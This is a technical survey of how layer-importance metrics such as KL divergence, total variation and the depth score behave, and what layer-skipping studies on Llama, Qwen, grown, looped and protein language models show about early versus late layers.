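
### Confident predictions hide changes

When one word has nearly all the probability, even a sizable change in the logits barely moves the probabilities. This is called saturation. The table shows what happens when the logit difference between two words falls by 1.

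| Intact probability of the favored word | Altered probability | KL divergence (nats) | L2 distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 26.9% | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 97.3% | 0.007 | 0.024 |
| 99.99% | 99.97% | 0.00007 | 0.0002 |

The internal change is the same in each row, but the KL divergence varies by a factor of more than 1,600. Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar example, in which adding 2 to a logit raises the probability by 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on the starting point.

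Saturation matters when measuring future effects because experimenters often use worked solutions to math problems. Felicio notes that on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, models are nearly certain about most tokens, and a few tokens account for most of the divergence. A layer could therefore shift the logits at every later position and still score close to zero. That effect is small if the question is how much the output changes, but not necessarily if the question is whether the layer's information reaches later tokens.

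*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) patched internal states in 48 pairs of prompts and found KL and Jensen-Shannon divergences of around 10⁻⁸, which is almost zero. Yet the overlap between the five most likely words before and after patching fell from 0.97 at the first layers to about 0.67 at layer 32. A likely explanation is that one word had almost all the probability, so the drop in overlap reflects changes among words the model would almost never produce, which barely affect either divergence.

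One remedy is to report the effect separately for confident and uncertain predictions. *Precision on Demand* (2026) does this for a model with compressed weights. It sorts positions into 20 groups by entropy and plots the average KL divergence and top-1 disagreement for each group. In a depth profile, the groups should be based on the intact model's entropy so that they are the same for every layer.

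Bounded measures also saturate. Once two predictions have no likely words in common, the total variation stays near 1 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence near 0.69, even if the logits move much further. If skipping either of the first two layers ruins the later predictions, these measures cannot show which skip does more damage inside the model.

### How often the choice matters

Different measures often pick out the same layers. Yan and colleagues patched each layer and ranked it by how much of the difference between two prompts it could transfer. When they replaced the Jensen-Shannon divergence with total variation or a symmetric KL divergence, seven to nine of the top ten layers stayed in the top ten. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared KL divergence with a measure of internal similarity on an instruction-following task in Llama-3.1-8B, and the two produced nearly identical maps of the important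 components.

In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide a counterexample. They use the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to intermediate layers, to count the tokens whose prediction comes close to the final one only in the last layers. For one version of the open model GPT-OSS-120B, they correlate the share of such tokens with accuracy on two math contests.

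| Measure of closeness | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.869 | 0.895 |
| KL divergence | −0.698 | 0.409 |
| Cosine distance between states | 0.633 | 0.172 |

On AIME, replacing one divergence with the other reverses the conclusion. Some of this reversal may be an artifact. Chen and colleagues sort the answers into five groups before computing a correlation, so each correlation is based on only five points. They also seem to use the same cutoff of 0.5 for all three measures, although 0.5 is close to the maximum of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and well within the normal range of KL divergence. The result does not carry over directly to future effects because the experiment involves no intervention, but it shows that a count based on a cutoff is more fragile than a ranking.

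### From single tokens to whole continuations

The measures so far compare predictions of one token. To compare everything the two models might write, let P(y) and Q(y) be the probabilities that the intact and altered models give to a whole continuation y. Each is a product of token probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term for each token. Averaging over continuations drawn from the intact model gives the formula that Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, state for language models:

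KL(P‖Q) = average over y drawn from P of [KL(p₁‖q₁) + KL(p₂‖q₂) + …]

Here p₁ and q₁ are the two predictions of the first token of y, p₂ and q₂ are the predictions of the second token given the first, and so on. The KL divergence between whole continuations is therefore the sum of the per-token divergences, averaged over texts that the intact model generates.

The result of teacher forcing depends on the choice of text. Suppose both models begin their answer with "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. After "yes" their predictions for the next word are identical, and after "no" the KL divergence between them is 2 nats. The KL divergence of the two-word continuation is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 nats. Teacher forcing gives 0 nats on a text that begins with "yes" and 2 nats on one that begins with "no".

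Nobody can compute the exact value for a real model, because it is an average over infinitely many possible texts. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) estimates it by sampling texts from the first model, computing the exact KL divergence at each token, and adding up the results. The paper proves that this estimate is right on average and never varies more than the usual one, which compares only the probabilities of the sampled tokens and can come out negative.

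Teacher forcing can therefore measure the divergence of free generation if the intact model wrote the texts by ordinary random sampling and the experimenter adds the per-token values instead of averaging them. Texts written by humans or generated by always choosing the most likely token do not meet the first condition. The standard protocol leaves out the prediction at the pivot, so its sum would cover the continuation from the second token on, given the first. The sum can be large even when the average is small. For example, at 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token continuation adds up to 5 nats.

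Even a correct estimate does not show whether the altered model's answers are worse. Felicio compared two ways of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL divergence on GSM8K, 0.10 nats, and nearly the same top-1 disagreement. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points and the other raised it by 4.8. *Sparse but Critical* compared a base model with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. On fixed texts, the base and trained models' predictions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for one training method and more than 98% for another. Yet when the trained model chose a small fraction of the tokens in the base model's answers, accuracy gradually rose to the trained model's level. When the base model chose a similarly small number of tokens in the trained model's answers, the gain from training disappeared.

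### Combining positions

A few large values can dominate the mean KL divergence over positions, so even this mean can behave partly like a maximum. For example, the mean is 0.01 nats if one of 100 positions has a KL divergence of 1 nat and the others have zero, and also if all 100 have 0.01 nats. If we take the square root at each position before averaging, the result is 0.01 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

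Felicio measured this concentration with an index that equals 1 when the divergence is the same at every token and falls as the divergence concentrates on fewer tokens. The index was 0.38 on GSM8K and 0.75 on ordinary text. This difference makes average KL divergences from different texts hard to compare. Among pairs of altered models whose top-1 disagreement differed by at least 10%, KL divergence ranked 10.8% in the wrong order across models and texts, but only 0.2% when the original model and the texts were the same. Total variation misranked 1.3% and 0.0%, respectively. A KL profile of one model on one set of texts should therefore rank its layers about as well as total variation would, but comparing two models requires total variation or a similar measure.

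### Normalization

Experimenters often divide an effect by some reference value. In activation patching, the second prompt provides one. *Test, then Route* measures how far a patch moves the logit difference toward its value in the run that supplied the state:

R = (patched − original) / (donor − original)

R is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the patch transfers the whole difference. Such ratios become unstable when the denominator is small.

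Yan and colleagues use a similar ratio with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, 1 − JS(patched, donor)/(D + 0.005), where D is the divergence between the two original runs. The added 0.005 prevents division by almost zero, but it inflates the score when D is small. If D is 0.001, a patch that does nothing scores 1 − 0.001/0.006 = 0.83. They drop the 40% of samples with the smallest D before averaging, which should remove most such cases. They also set negative scores to zero, so a layer that moves the prediction away from the donor's looks the same as one with no effect.

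Skipping a layer involves no donor run, so there is no natural value for 100%. Dividing every layer's effect by the largest one makes the shapes of two profiles easy to compare but hides their sizes. If all the effects in one model are ten times smaller than in another, the two normalized profiles may still look identical. The relative change in a later layer's contribution is divided by the length of what that layer normally adds, so a layer that adds very little can show a large relative change after a small absolute one.

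### The depth score

Csordás and colleagues use the depth score to reduce a whole profile to one number. With e(l) as the effect of layer l, the formula is:

depth score = [1·e(1) + 2·e(2) + … + L·e(L)] / [e(1) + e(2) + … + e(L)]

The term e(l) can be either the effect on the predictions or the average effect on the contributions of all later layers. A higher score means that more of the total effect comes from late layers. The score is used to test whether harder problems make a model rely on deeper layers.

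The weakness of the depth score is that very different profiles can have the same average. In a four-layer model, effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give (4 + 6 + 6 + 4)/10 = 2.0, and effects of 4, 0, 0 and 2 also give (4 + 8)/6 = 2.0. Each layer in the first profile has a slightly smaller effect than the one below, while the middle layers in the second have no effect. Multiplying every effect by the same factor also leaves the score unchanged, so a harder problem that doubled every layer's effect would get the same score.

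The score also depends on the metric. Using KL divergence instead of L2 distance roughly squares the effects. Squaring them lowers the first model's score to 1.67 and the second's to 1.60.

Equal updates and equal reading weights produce a straight-line profile, which has a depth score of (L + 1)/3. The score of a 32-layer model should therefore be compared with 11 rather than with the midpoint of 16.5, and a score of 11 is not evidence that the late layers do less. Raw scores are not comparable between models of different depth because this baseline depends on L.

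### When accuracy is the metric

Many studies of layer importance use benchmark accuracy instead of a divergence. In these studies, the scoring method matters as much as the choice of measure discussed above. In likelihood scoring, the researcher compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers. In generation scoring, the model writes an answer token by token.

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. Under two versions of likelihood scoring, accuracy fell substantially only when they removed the earliest layers. Under generation scoring, it also fell substantially when they removed middle or deep layers. The questions and models were the same, so the difference came from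 the scoring.

Their results on other benchmarks fit this pattern, although here the tasks differ as well.

| Benchmark and model | Scoring | Largest drops in accuracy | Layers concerned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag (common sense), Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | 30 to 50 points, depending on the variant | Early |
| MathQA (math, multiple choice), Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | 6 to 8 points | Early, with some loss into the middle |
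| Looking up a value by its key, Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | 80 points | The first few |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | Generation | More than 50 points | Several, including 6, 23 and 35 |

This is probably partly because a written answer has many more places to go wrong. Suppose removing a layer causes a fatal mistake at 0.5% of tokens. A model that makes a single choice would lose about half a percentage point, but one that writes 200 tokens would fail about 63% of the time. Some failures may also come from formatting the answer badly or stopping at the wrong point, rather than from faulty reasoning. A large drop in generation therefore shows that the model needs the layer to produce good answers, but not that the layer does the reasoning.

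*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) supports the finding but narrows it. Removing a single layer sometimes sharply reduced scores in math and programming, but scores on summaries remained largely stable, even though the model has to write those out too. The critical layers differed between Qwen and Mistral models. Song and colleagues also found differences between models. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B lost the most on GSM8K when they removed early or middle layers.

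Removing a layer can greatly reduce accuracy even if the layer has no future effect, as with layer 35 of Qwen3-8B. Song and colleagues describe it as the final layer, which is consistent with numbering the model's 36 layers from zero. Without it, the model loses more than half of its correct GSM8K answers, but the final layer's future effect is zero by construction. All of that loss must come from the predictions at the positions where the layer is missing, and from the wrong words those predictions add to the text.

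### Which metric suits which question

Computing a metric takes almost no time compared with running the model, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several and checking where their results differ. The research question should determine the main metric.

| Question | Suitable metric |
| --- | --- |
| How much do later predictions change overall? | Total variation or Jensen-Shannon divergence, as a mean and a maximum |
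| Does the altered model rule out words that the intact model considers possible? | KL divergence from intact to altered |
| Does the layer's information reach later tokens even where the model is confident? | Logit difference, or the relative change in later contributions |
| Does the model still prefer one given answer to another? | Logit difference, with a check that both answers keep a reasonable probability |
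| Does the altered model predict real text worse? | Average target log-probability |
| Would the model's first choice of word change? | Top-1 disagreement, with 32-bit logits |
| How different would freely written continuations be? | Sum of per-token KL divergences on texts sampled from the intact model |
| Can the model still solve the task? | Accuracy of generated answers |

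## What the measurements show about early and late layers

The main result so far is that layers in the first half of a model affect later predictions much more than layers in the second half. Csordás and colleagues found this in Llama 3.1 70B, an open 80-layer model from Meta. They repeated the measurement on the 8B and 405B versions, on a 70B version trained to follow instructions, and on Qwen 3 8B, 14B and 32B. For the NeurIPS conference, they added the OLMo 2 family and drew the same conclusions. Most of their plots are based on only ten problems, picked at random from GSM8K.

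### A drop near the middle

The researchers skipped each layer in two ways, once at every position and once only at positions up to a random pivot. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers published these results only as plots, so the values are approximate.

| Intervention and readout | First half of the layers | Second half of the layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skip everywhere, change in what higher layers add | Large | Small |
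| Skip everywhere, change in predictions | Large | About as large |
| Skip up to the pivot, change in what higher layers add at later tokens | Large | Almost none, except for a few layers at the very top |
| Skip up to the pivot, change in later predictions | Large | Much smaller |

A late layer's output at one position affects the prediction at that position but barely affects predictions at later ones. Late layers also depend little on each other. Skipping one changes the model's output, but the layers above it still add nearly the same vectors.

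The model's architecture alone would cause the effect to decline somewhat in later layers, but with equal updates and equal reading weights, layer 40 would still have about half the effect of layer 1. The researchers instead describe a stark difference between the two halves of the model.

The heat map, which shows how much each higher layer changes what it adds, does not have this built-in decline. In the toy model, layer l adds r(l)c(l) at the next token, and skipping layer s lowers this by r(l)u(s). The relative change is therefore

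change in layer l = u(s)/c(l)

For a given higher layer, this effect depends only on the size of the removed update. If all updates were the same size, removing layer 70's update would change layer 80 as much as removing layer 10's. The heat map shows almost no late-layer effects, which must have another cause, such as smaller updates or updates that later tokens do not use.

The low values for late layers are more convincing because each value in the heat map is the maximum across all measured positions in the ten problems. But a rare effect could easily be absent from ten problems. If a late layer mattered for later tokens in one problem out of 20, a random sample of ten would contain no such problem 60% of the time.

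Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found some independent support using different models and a different intervention. When they froze the context about halfway through the layers, the models answered questions about capitals and one-digit sums almost as well as before.

### What the late layers do instead

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers refines the probability distribution for the next token, using information already in the residual stream. On this view, the late layers do not produce intermediate results for use at later tokens. Three further measurements on Llama 3.1 70B support this interpretation, although none involves an intervention.

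One measurement uses the logit lens to get a prediction at each layer and compares it with the final prediction. Around the middle of the model, the KL divergence between the two begins to fall and the overlap between their five most likely tokens begins to rise. Both changes start at about the depth where the effects on later tokens fade. Some convergence is inevitable because the logit lens reproduces the final prediction exactly after the last layer, so the informative part is where the convergence starts.

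Another measurement uses cosine similarity to compare the direction of each layer's contribution with that of the residual stream. A value near zero means the layer writes in a new direction, a negative value means it erases part of what is there, and a positive value means it strengthens what is there. The similarity is near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a while, and then largely negative through the rest of the first half. It turns positive again quite suddenly around the middle.

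The cosine similarity is a crude summary of what a layer does. The researchers note that a layer that both strengthens an old feature and writes a new one would score as positive. Models probably also store more features than the stream has dimensions, so a new feature need not be at a right angle to the others.

The third measurement is the length of each layer's contribution divided by the length of the residual stream. This ratio is fairly steady in the first half of the layers, drops near the middle, and rises again in the last few layers. The drop is steepest for attention. In the toy model, a smaller ratio produces a smaller value in the heat map, so the drop in the ratio and the drop in future effect are partly the same finding.

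The evidence suggests that most of what late layers add serves the prediction at the same position, but this "refining" still matters. Skipping a late layer can change the current prediction about as much as skipping an early one, and in tests by Song and colleagues, Qwen3-8B did much worse on GSM8K without its last layer.

### Skipping layers at every token

Earlier studies of layer importance removed layers at every position, with no pivot. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark found that models tolerate losing most single layers or having neighboring layers swapped, except near the bottom and the top. Other researchers removed up to half of the layers of some open models and, after a little further training, found little loss of accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU. In all of these studies, math performance suffered more.

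Without a pivot, these experiments cannot separate a layer's effect on the current prediction from its effect on later ones. Robustness on MMLU is especially weak evidence about later tokens, because the model only has to choose one of the listed answers, which takes a single prediction with no generated text after it.

The exception for math more plausibly arises because small errors accumulate over a long written solution than because late layers prepare intermediate results for later steps. In the pivot experiment, which used math problems, late layers still had little effect on later predictions. Some doubt remains because teacher forcing supplies text containing correct intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to compute.

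Different ways of summarizing the results probably explain much of the apparent conflict between the tolerance that Lad and colleagues found and the finding that nearly every layer matters for current predictions. Csordás and colleagues report the largest change at any position, so a layer scores high if it matters even once in the ten problems. Such a layer can still make little difference to average accuracy.

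Lad and colleagues also observed that attention to the previous five tokens gradually decreases through the layers. Csordás and colleagues object that this does not show that late layers use less of the context, because attention may move to more distant tokens or spread over more of them. An intervention avoids this ambiguity.

### Differences between models

All three sizes of Llama 3.1 show the same pattern. Training the 70B model to follow instructions slightly increased the effect of every layer on later predictions, but the gap between the two halves remained. The gap is smaller in Qwen 3 8B and 14B, though still visible.

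Qwen 3 32B differs from the other models in that its early layers hardly use each other's output at earlier tokens, though its late layers also have a reduced effect on later predictions. When the experimenter skips a lower layer at the context tokens, only the layers from around layer 40 onward respond, and almost all the lower layers affect them. A single layer collects most of the information from earlier tokens at once.

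An early layer in Qwen 3 32B can therefore seem unimportant to anyone who looks only at the next few layers, because what it adds stays in the residual stream until a much later layer uses it. This delay can show up in a heat map but not in a depth profile of the predictions.

Hu and colleagues extended the comparison to Qwen 2.5, an earlier family, at sizes of 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For each size they tested a base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and a distilled version further trained on reasoning texts generated by the model DeepSeek-R1. They also applied the layer-skipping protocol and found that second-half layers had much less influence on later computation and predictions at every size. Like Csordás and colleagues, they present these results only as plots.

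Their numbers come from measures that do not involve skipping. They define the effective depth of a model as the point where it seems to change from building features to refining a prediction, and they locate this point in three ways:

1. The average cosine similarity between the contributions and the residual stream turns from negative to positive.
2. The KL divergence between the logit-lens prediction and the final one falls below half of its maximum.
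3. The five most likely tokens in the logit-lens prediction first overlap by more than 0.3 with the final five.

For Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, these points are the 47th, 58th and 60th of 64 layers, or 0.73, 0.91 and 0.94 of the total depth. The table gives these fractions for the base models on GSM8K, with those for the distilled versions in parentheses.

| Base model | Layers | Cosine similarity | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
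| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 0.61 (0.61) | 0.82 (0.07) | 0.86 (0.86) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 0.43 (0.61) | 0.86 (0.89) | 0.89 (0.93) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0.65 (0.65) | 0.85 (0.83) | 0.96 (0.94) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.73 (0.67) | 0.91 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.92) |

The measures give very different results. According to the cosine measure, the last 17 layers of the 32B model refine the prediction, but according to the overlap measure, only the last four do. Much of this gap may come from the cutoffs, since a different overlap threshold would change how many layers count. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are simple and somewhat unstable, especially the two that use the logit lens. The value of 0.07 for the distilled 1.5B model is an example, since the same model scores 0.75 on HellaSwag and 0.89 on AIME24, a set of math contest problems.

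The claim that late layers only refine the prediction fits Llama 3.1 70B better than Qwen2.5-32B. In Llama, the logit-lens prediction starts to approach the final one at about the depth where skipping a layer stops having much effect on later token predictions. In Qwen, that effect is already small in the second half of the model, but the logit-lens prediction stays far from the final one until about nine tenths of the depth. The Qwen layers between these two points may do substantial computation that only the current position uses, or they may already hold a good prediction in a form that the logit lens cannot decode.

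The distilled models allow a test of whether better reasoning comes from using more layers for each token. The table shows no consistent increase in effective depth after distillation, and at 32B all three values fall slightly. Hu and colleagues suggest that the distilled models reason better because they write longer solutions. However, the distilled models started from ordinary pretrained ones, and Csordás and colleagues found that fine-tuning did little to change how a pretrained model uses its layers. A model that learned to reason earlier in its training might use its layers differently.

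### More layers, but the same proportions

Deeper models generally perform better. In a regression on 132 base models from a public leaderboard, Csordás and colleagues found that the number of layers predicted performance even after they controlled for model width. The added layers probably do something useful, so they asked whether a deeper model performs new kinds of computation or divides the same computation into smaller steps.

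Researchers tried to predict the internal states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map from the small model's state to the large model's state and measured the error. The small model has 28 layers and the large one has 48, so this took 1,344 maps. The error tended to be lowest between layers at the same relative depth, such as the layers halfway up each model.

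This suggests that the large model spreads similar work over more layers. The results of Hu and colleagues also support this, since effective depth grows with model size but changes less as a share of total depth. Neither result is very strong, though. The linear maps cover only one pair of models, and they show that similar information is present at similar relative depths, but the two models could still compute it differently. Hu and colleagues tested four model sizes but only three depths, because the 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers. The share also varies across the base models, from 0.43 to 0.73 on GSM8K by the cosine measure.

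### Harder problems

If a question requires several dependent steps and the model does them internally, the later steps should happen in later layers. Harder questions should therefore shift the depth profile toward later layers.

Csordás and colleagues looked for this shift in two datasets. MQuAKE has questions with a known number of steps, or hops, and MATH has math problems with difficulty ratings. They drew 20 examples for each number of hops and each difficulty level, and calculated the depth score. The score did not rise with difficulty in the Llama or the Qwen 3 models.

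Residual erasure gave a similar result for individual prompts. In a chain of arithmetic operations, all the tokens stopped mattering at about the same depth. If the model had worked through the operations in order, the tokens for later operations should have mattered up to higher layers. The Qwen 3 models used the tokens up to higher layers than the Llama models, but the depth still did not depend on the order of the operations.

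Hu and colleagues compared three tasks: HellaSwag (everyday common sense), GSM8K (grade-school math) and AIME24 (contest math). For Qwen2.5-32B, the cosine measure gave 0.69, 0.73 and 0.73, and the KL measure gave 0.95, 0.91 and 0.94. Here too, depth shows no clear relation to difficulty.

Not all of the evidence agrees. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* tests models on questions about family stories that require combining a controlled number of relationships. Using causal patching, it finds that pretrained models generally need more layers to combine information from different tokens when the chain of relationships is longer. Using the logit lens, it also finds that some of the larger models reach plausible answers in fewer layers when the task is easier. The paper calls this evidence limited for pretrained models, but finds a clearer effect in models fine-tuned on the task,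 especially when the fine-tuning is not designed to preserve their general language ability.

The failures on two-step questions that Tirosh and colleagues cite are also consistent with this account, since finishing the first step too late can cause a failure only if models sometimes carry out dependent steps in successive layers.

The results may conflict partly because a depth score is too coarse to detect the shift. If 5% of the total effect moved from layer 30 to layer 40 on harder problems, the depth score would rise by only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 layers. With 20 examples per level and maxima that depend on a few positions, noise could easily hide such a change. Causal patching follows the information that the task requires, so it can detect a shift that involves only a small part of what the layers do. The flat depth scores are good evidence against a large shift of the whole profile toward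 later layers, but weak evidence against a small shift in the layers that solve the problem.

The type of task may also matter. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* applies layer skipping to complete records of models working as agents, which plan over many turns and use tools for research, programming and work with tables. The depth profile differs from that of static, single-turn tasks, so results from ten school math problems may not apply to longer work.

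Csordás and colleagues also found exceptions in small, 244-million-parameter models that they trained from scratch on arithmetic. Some models learned to predict both the questions and the answers, as an ordinary language model does, and others only the answers. Among the standard transformers, those that learned only the answers used more of their layers when processing the answers. This is likely because questions are hard to guess, and a model that must predict them well uses some of its layers to spread probability carefully over many possible words, which leaves fewer layers for solving the problem.

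All the models that the researchers trained from scratch showed some tendency to handle later steps in higher layers. The tendency was stronger in MoEUT, a design that reuses the same layers at several depths. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, leaving out the questions raised the standard transformer's accuracy from 41% to 48% and MoEUT's from 36% to 63%. These results suggest that the usual profile depends on the training task and the model's design. However, the evidence about depth comes from erasure on only four examples, and the researchers judged the patterns by eye.

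### Models that use their late layers more

Further evidence that training shapes the profile comes from Kapl and colleagues, who compared ordinary training with two methods that grow a model during training by copying some of its layers. The complete models have either 360 million parameters and 32 layers or 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers. MIDAS, an existing method, repeatedly copies the middle block of four layers. LIDAS, their own variant, copies the four layers around the exact middle of the model.

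At 1.7 billion parameters, both kinds of grown model had higher depth scores than the ordinary model on MATH and MQuAKE, and the difference was larger on MATH. At 360 million, the difference on MATH was smaller, and on MQuAKE only the MIDAS model scored higher than the ordinary one.

Kapl and colleagues also checked the late layers with the tuned lens, which works like the logit lens but first uses a small trained map to convert the state into the form that the output step needs. On a task that requires giving the value of a variable, the ordinary 1.7B model reached its final accuracy by layer 18 of 24, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Using the tuned lens makes it less likely that this difference comes only from how the models encode their intermediate predictions.

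Looped models, which are related to grown ones, run the same layers several times in a row, so one set of weights is used at several depths. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) compared two looped designs with the ordinary and LIDAS models. One design runs a block of four layers six times. The other runs four bottom layers once, a block of four middle layers four times, and four top layers once. Both designs have 24 layers of computation and had higher depth scores than the ordinary model.

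The table shows how these models performed. All have the same width as the 1.7B model. The reasoning tasks are simple exercises such as copying words and looking up variables.

| Model | Layers with their own weights | Depth score, compared with ordinary training | Loss on held-out text | Math word problems | Reasoning tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 24 | – | 1.96 | 13.6% | 34.6% |
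| MIDAS | 24 | Higher | 1.97 | 15.9% | 40.9% |
| LIDAS | 24 | Higher | 1.96 | 18.2% | 48.0% |
| Four layers, run six times | 4 | Higher | 2.12 | 3.4% | 33.8% |
| Loop only in the middle | 12 | Higher | 2.05 | 6.9% | 39.9% |
| LN-Scaling | 24 | Lower | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.4% |

The last row comes from the 2025 study, whose scores for the first three models differ from those in the table by less than one percentage point. LN-Scaling divides the normalized input to each sublayer in layer l by √l. It was designed to make late layers more useful, but Kapl and colleagues found that it lowered the depth score at both model sizes.

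A higher depth score does not reliably indicate a better model. LN-Scaling had a lower depth score than the ordinary model but improved accuracy on the reasoning tasks by almost ten points. The looped model, which runs four layers six times, has a higher depth score than the ordinary model but performs worse on every measure in the table. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the looped model because it has far fewer weights. An unlooped model with the same four layers does even worse, with a loss of 2.29 and 16.6% accuracy on the reasoning tasks.

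Growth avoids that problem, because a grown model has as many weights as an ordinary one. The grown models matched the ordinary model's loss with about 77% of its training compute and did better on math and reasoning. More useful late layers plausibly contributed to these gains, but growth also changes other things. For example, the middle blocks become similar to one another, and in MIDAS the top block has stayed at the top since the model had only eight layers. Kapl and colleagues also found that the residual stream grows more slowly in the LIDAS and looped models, which alone could raise the measured effect of late layers.

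The results show that a 24-layer transformer need not have weak late layers. But they are not a fully independent check of the original finding. Kapl and colleagues used the original study's code with its default settings and the same fixed set of GSM8K prompts, and the 2026 study kept those prompts. An oddity in the prompts or the code would therefore affect all three studies. The researchers repeated the training with another random seed only for the 360M models, and only to compare benchmark scores.

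### Protein models

The study by Siji and colleagues moves furthest from the original setting, using proteins instead of school math as its data. It covers 26 versions of protein language models from seven families, including models trained to predict the next amino acid, fill in masked ones, or remove noise step by step. Six of its authors also worked on the 2025 study of grown models, and it adapts the same protocol. Most of the measurements use 40 randomly chosen proteins.

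In most model families, skipping a late layer had little effect on later computation at other positions. In ESM2, a family of protein models trained to fill in masked amino acids, this pattern is visible at 35 million parameters, clear from 150 million, and stronger as the models grow. At 15 billion parameters, much of the second half of the network has little effect. Text models show the same pattern, which suggests that the declining effect of later layers does not depend on features specific to language or on predicting from left to right.

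ProGen3 follows the same pattern, but the contrast between early and late layers does not increase with model size. ProGen3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Siji and colleagues suggest that this design may help a model make better use of its layers, but they did not isolate its effect.

The five families that do not work from left to right have a second region of weak effects in the early layers. Siji and colleagues suggest that these layers develop features that other positions do not use until later. That would resemble Qwen 3 32B, where what the early layers compute at the context tokens has little effect until about layer 40.

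Another possible explanation is that the researchers skipped layers at scattered positions in these five families instead of using a pivot, so intact neighbors may have supplied early features that a skipped position lacked. However, the states in the weak regions are also very similar from layer to layer, which is evidence against this explanation because measuring similarity requires no intervention. The similarity supports the idea of an early stage in which states change little, but it does not show why that stage has weak effects on other positions.

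Early layers usually have stronger effects than late layers, but this pattern partly reverses in ESM3. Its weakest layers are mainly in the first half, and the late layers form a second, less distinct weak region. ESM3 can process a protein's amino-acid sequence, its three-dimensional structure, or both. Siji and colleagues ran 50 proteins through the model twice, once as sequences and once as structures, and compared the resulting states.

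Sequence and structure inputs produced very similar states through the first 60% of the layers. In later layers, the states diverged and skipping had stronger effects. Accuracy at predicting the effects of mutations, measured after each layer, was also nearly flat over the first 60% and rose mainly after that. The researchers suggest that the early layers bring sequence and structure into a common form, while later layers do most of the computation for the prediction. DPLM2, which also handles both kinds of input, shows the usual profile instead. It started as a trained sequence model and learned about structure only afterward, so the order of training may determine which layers compute the information that other positions use.

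## Why a small effect does not show that a layer does little

In most of the models tested so far, skipping a late layer at the context tokens barely changes later predictions. The simplest explanation is that the layer contributes little. The effect may also be small because few layers above it read the context, its update is small compared with the residual stream, later components compensate for its absence, or another layer does the same thing. Experiments can partly distinguish these explanations.

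### Fewer layers left to read the context

In the toy model with equal updates and equal reading weights, a layer's effect falls linearly to zero at the last layer. With 80 layers, as in Llama 3.1 70B, the average effect would be 59.5 units in the first half and 19.5 in the second. The early layers would look about three times as important as the late ones, although every layer made the same update.

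If every layer read the context equally, a layer's effect on later tokens would fall steadily as fewer layers remained after it. Between layers 35 and 45, it would fall from 45 units to 35, or by 22%. Csordás and colleagues saw a much sharper drop near the middle, so under this assumption the number of remaining layers cannot explain all of it.

The layers probably don't all use the context equally. In the residual erasure experiments on Llama models, tokens mattered only up to about the middle layers. Hu and colleagues also found a marked decline in the second half of Qwen 2.5 models, using both residual erasure and a gradient-based method. The table shows what the toy rule predicts for an 80-layer model if all layers make the same update but later tokens stop using the context at some depth.

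| Last layer that reads the context | Average effect, layers 1 to 40 | Average effect, layers 41 to 80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 59.5 | 19.5 |
| 56 | 35.5 | 3.0 |
| 40 | 19.5 | 0 |

If reading stops at layer 56, the gap between the halves grows from a factor of three to a factor of twelve. If it stops at layer 40, the second half has no future effect. Much of the observed drop could therefore come from where later tokens stop reading, regardless of what the late layers write. The measurement would still be correct, since what the late layers add at the context tokens goes unused, but it would be weak evidence of how much these layers compute. It also wouldn't show whether the upper layers learned in training not to read the context because late layers write nothing useful there, or whether the causation ran the other way.

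The depth at which a model stops reading a token also depends on the task. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) gives an example from a 12-layer model with 160 million parameters. In three neighboring layers at a time, the experiment replaced the state at the second mention of a name with a state that carried another name. The logit difference changed by 0.45, 0.39, 0.44 and 0.13, going from the lowest three layers to the highest three. The effect hardly fell over the first nine layers, so the model must still have been reading this token in its upper layers. The result comes from one task and one checkpoint early in training.

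An experimenter can account for the number of layers left above layer s by comparing the effect of skipping layer s at the context tokens with the effect of overwriting the entire context states just above it. Overwriting shows how much any change at that depth could matter. If both effects are small, later tokens take little information from the context above layer s, so the skip result is weak evidence about what layer s does. If overwriting has a large effect and skipping has almost none, later tokens still use the context, but their predictions don't require what layer s added. The standard protocol does not include this comparison.

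The number of layers above a given layer does not by itself determine how large that layer's effect is. The models that Kapl and colleagues grew during training rely more on their late layers than an ordinary model of the same depth does. In ESM3, the layers with the weakest effects are mainly in the first half, even though those layers have the most layers above them.

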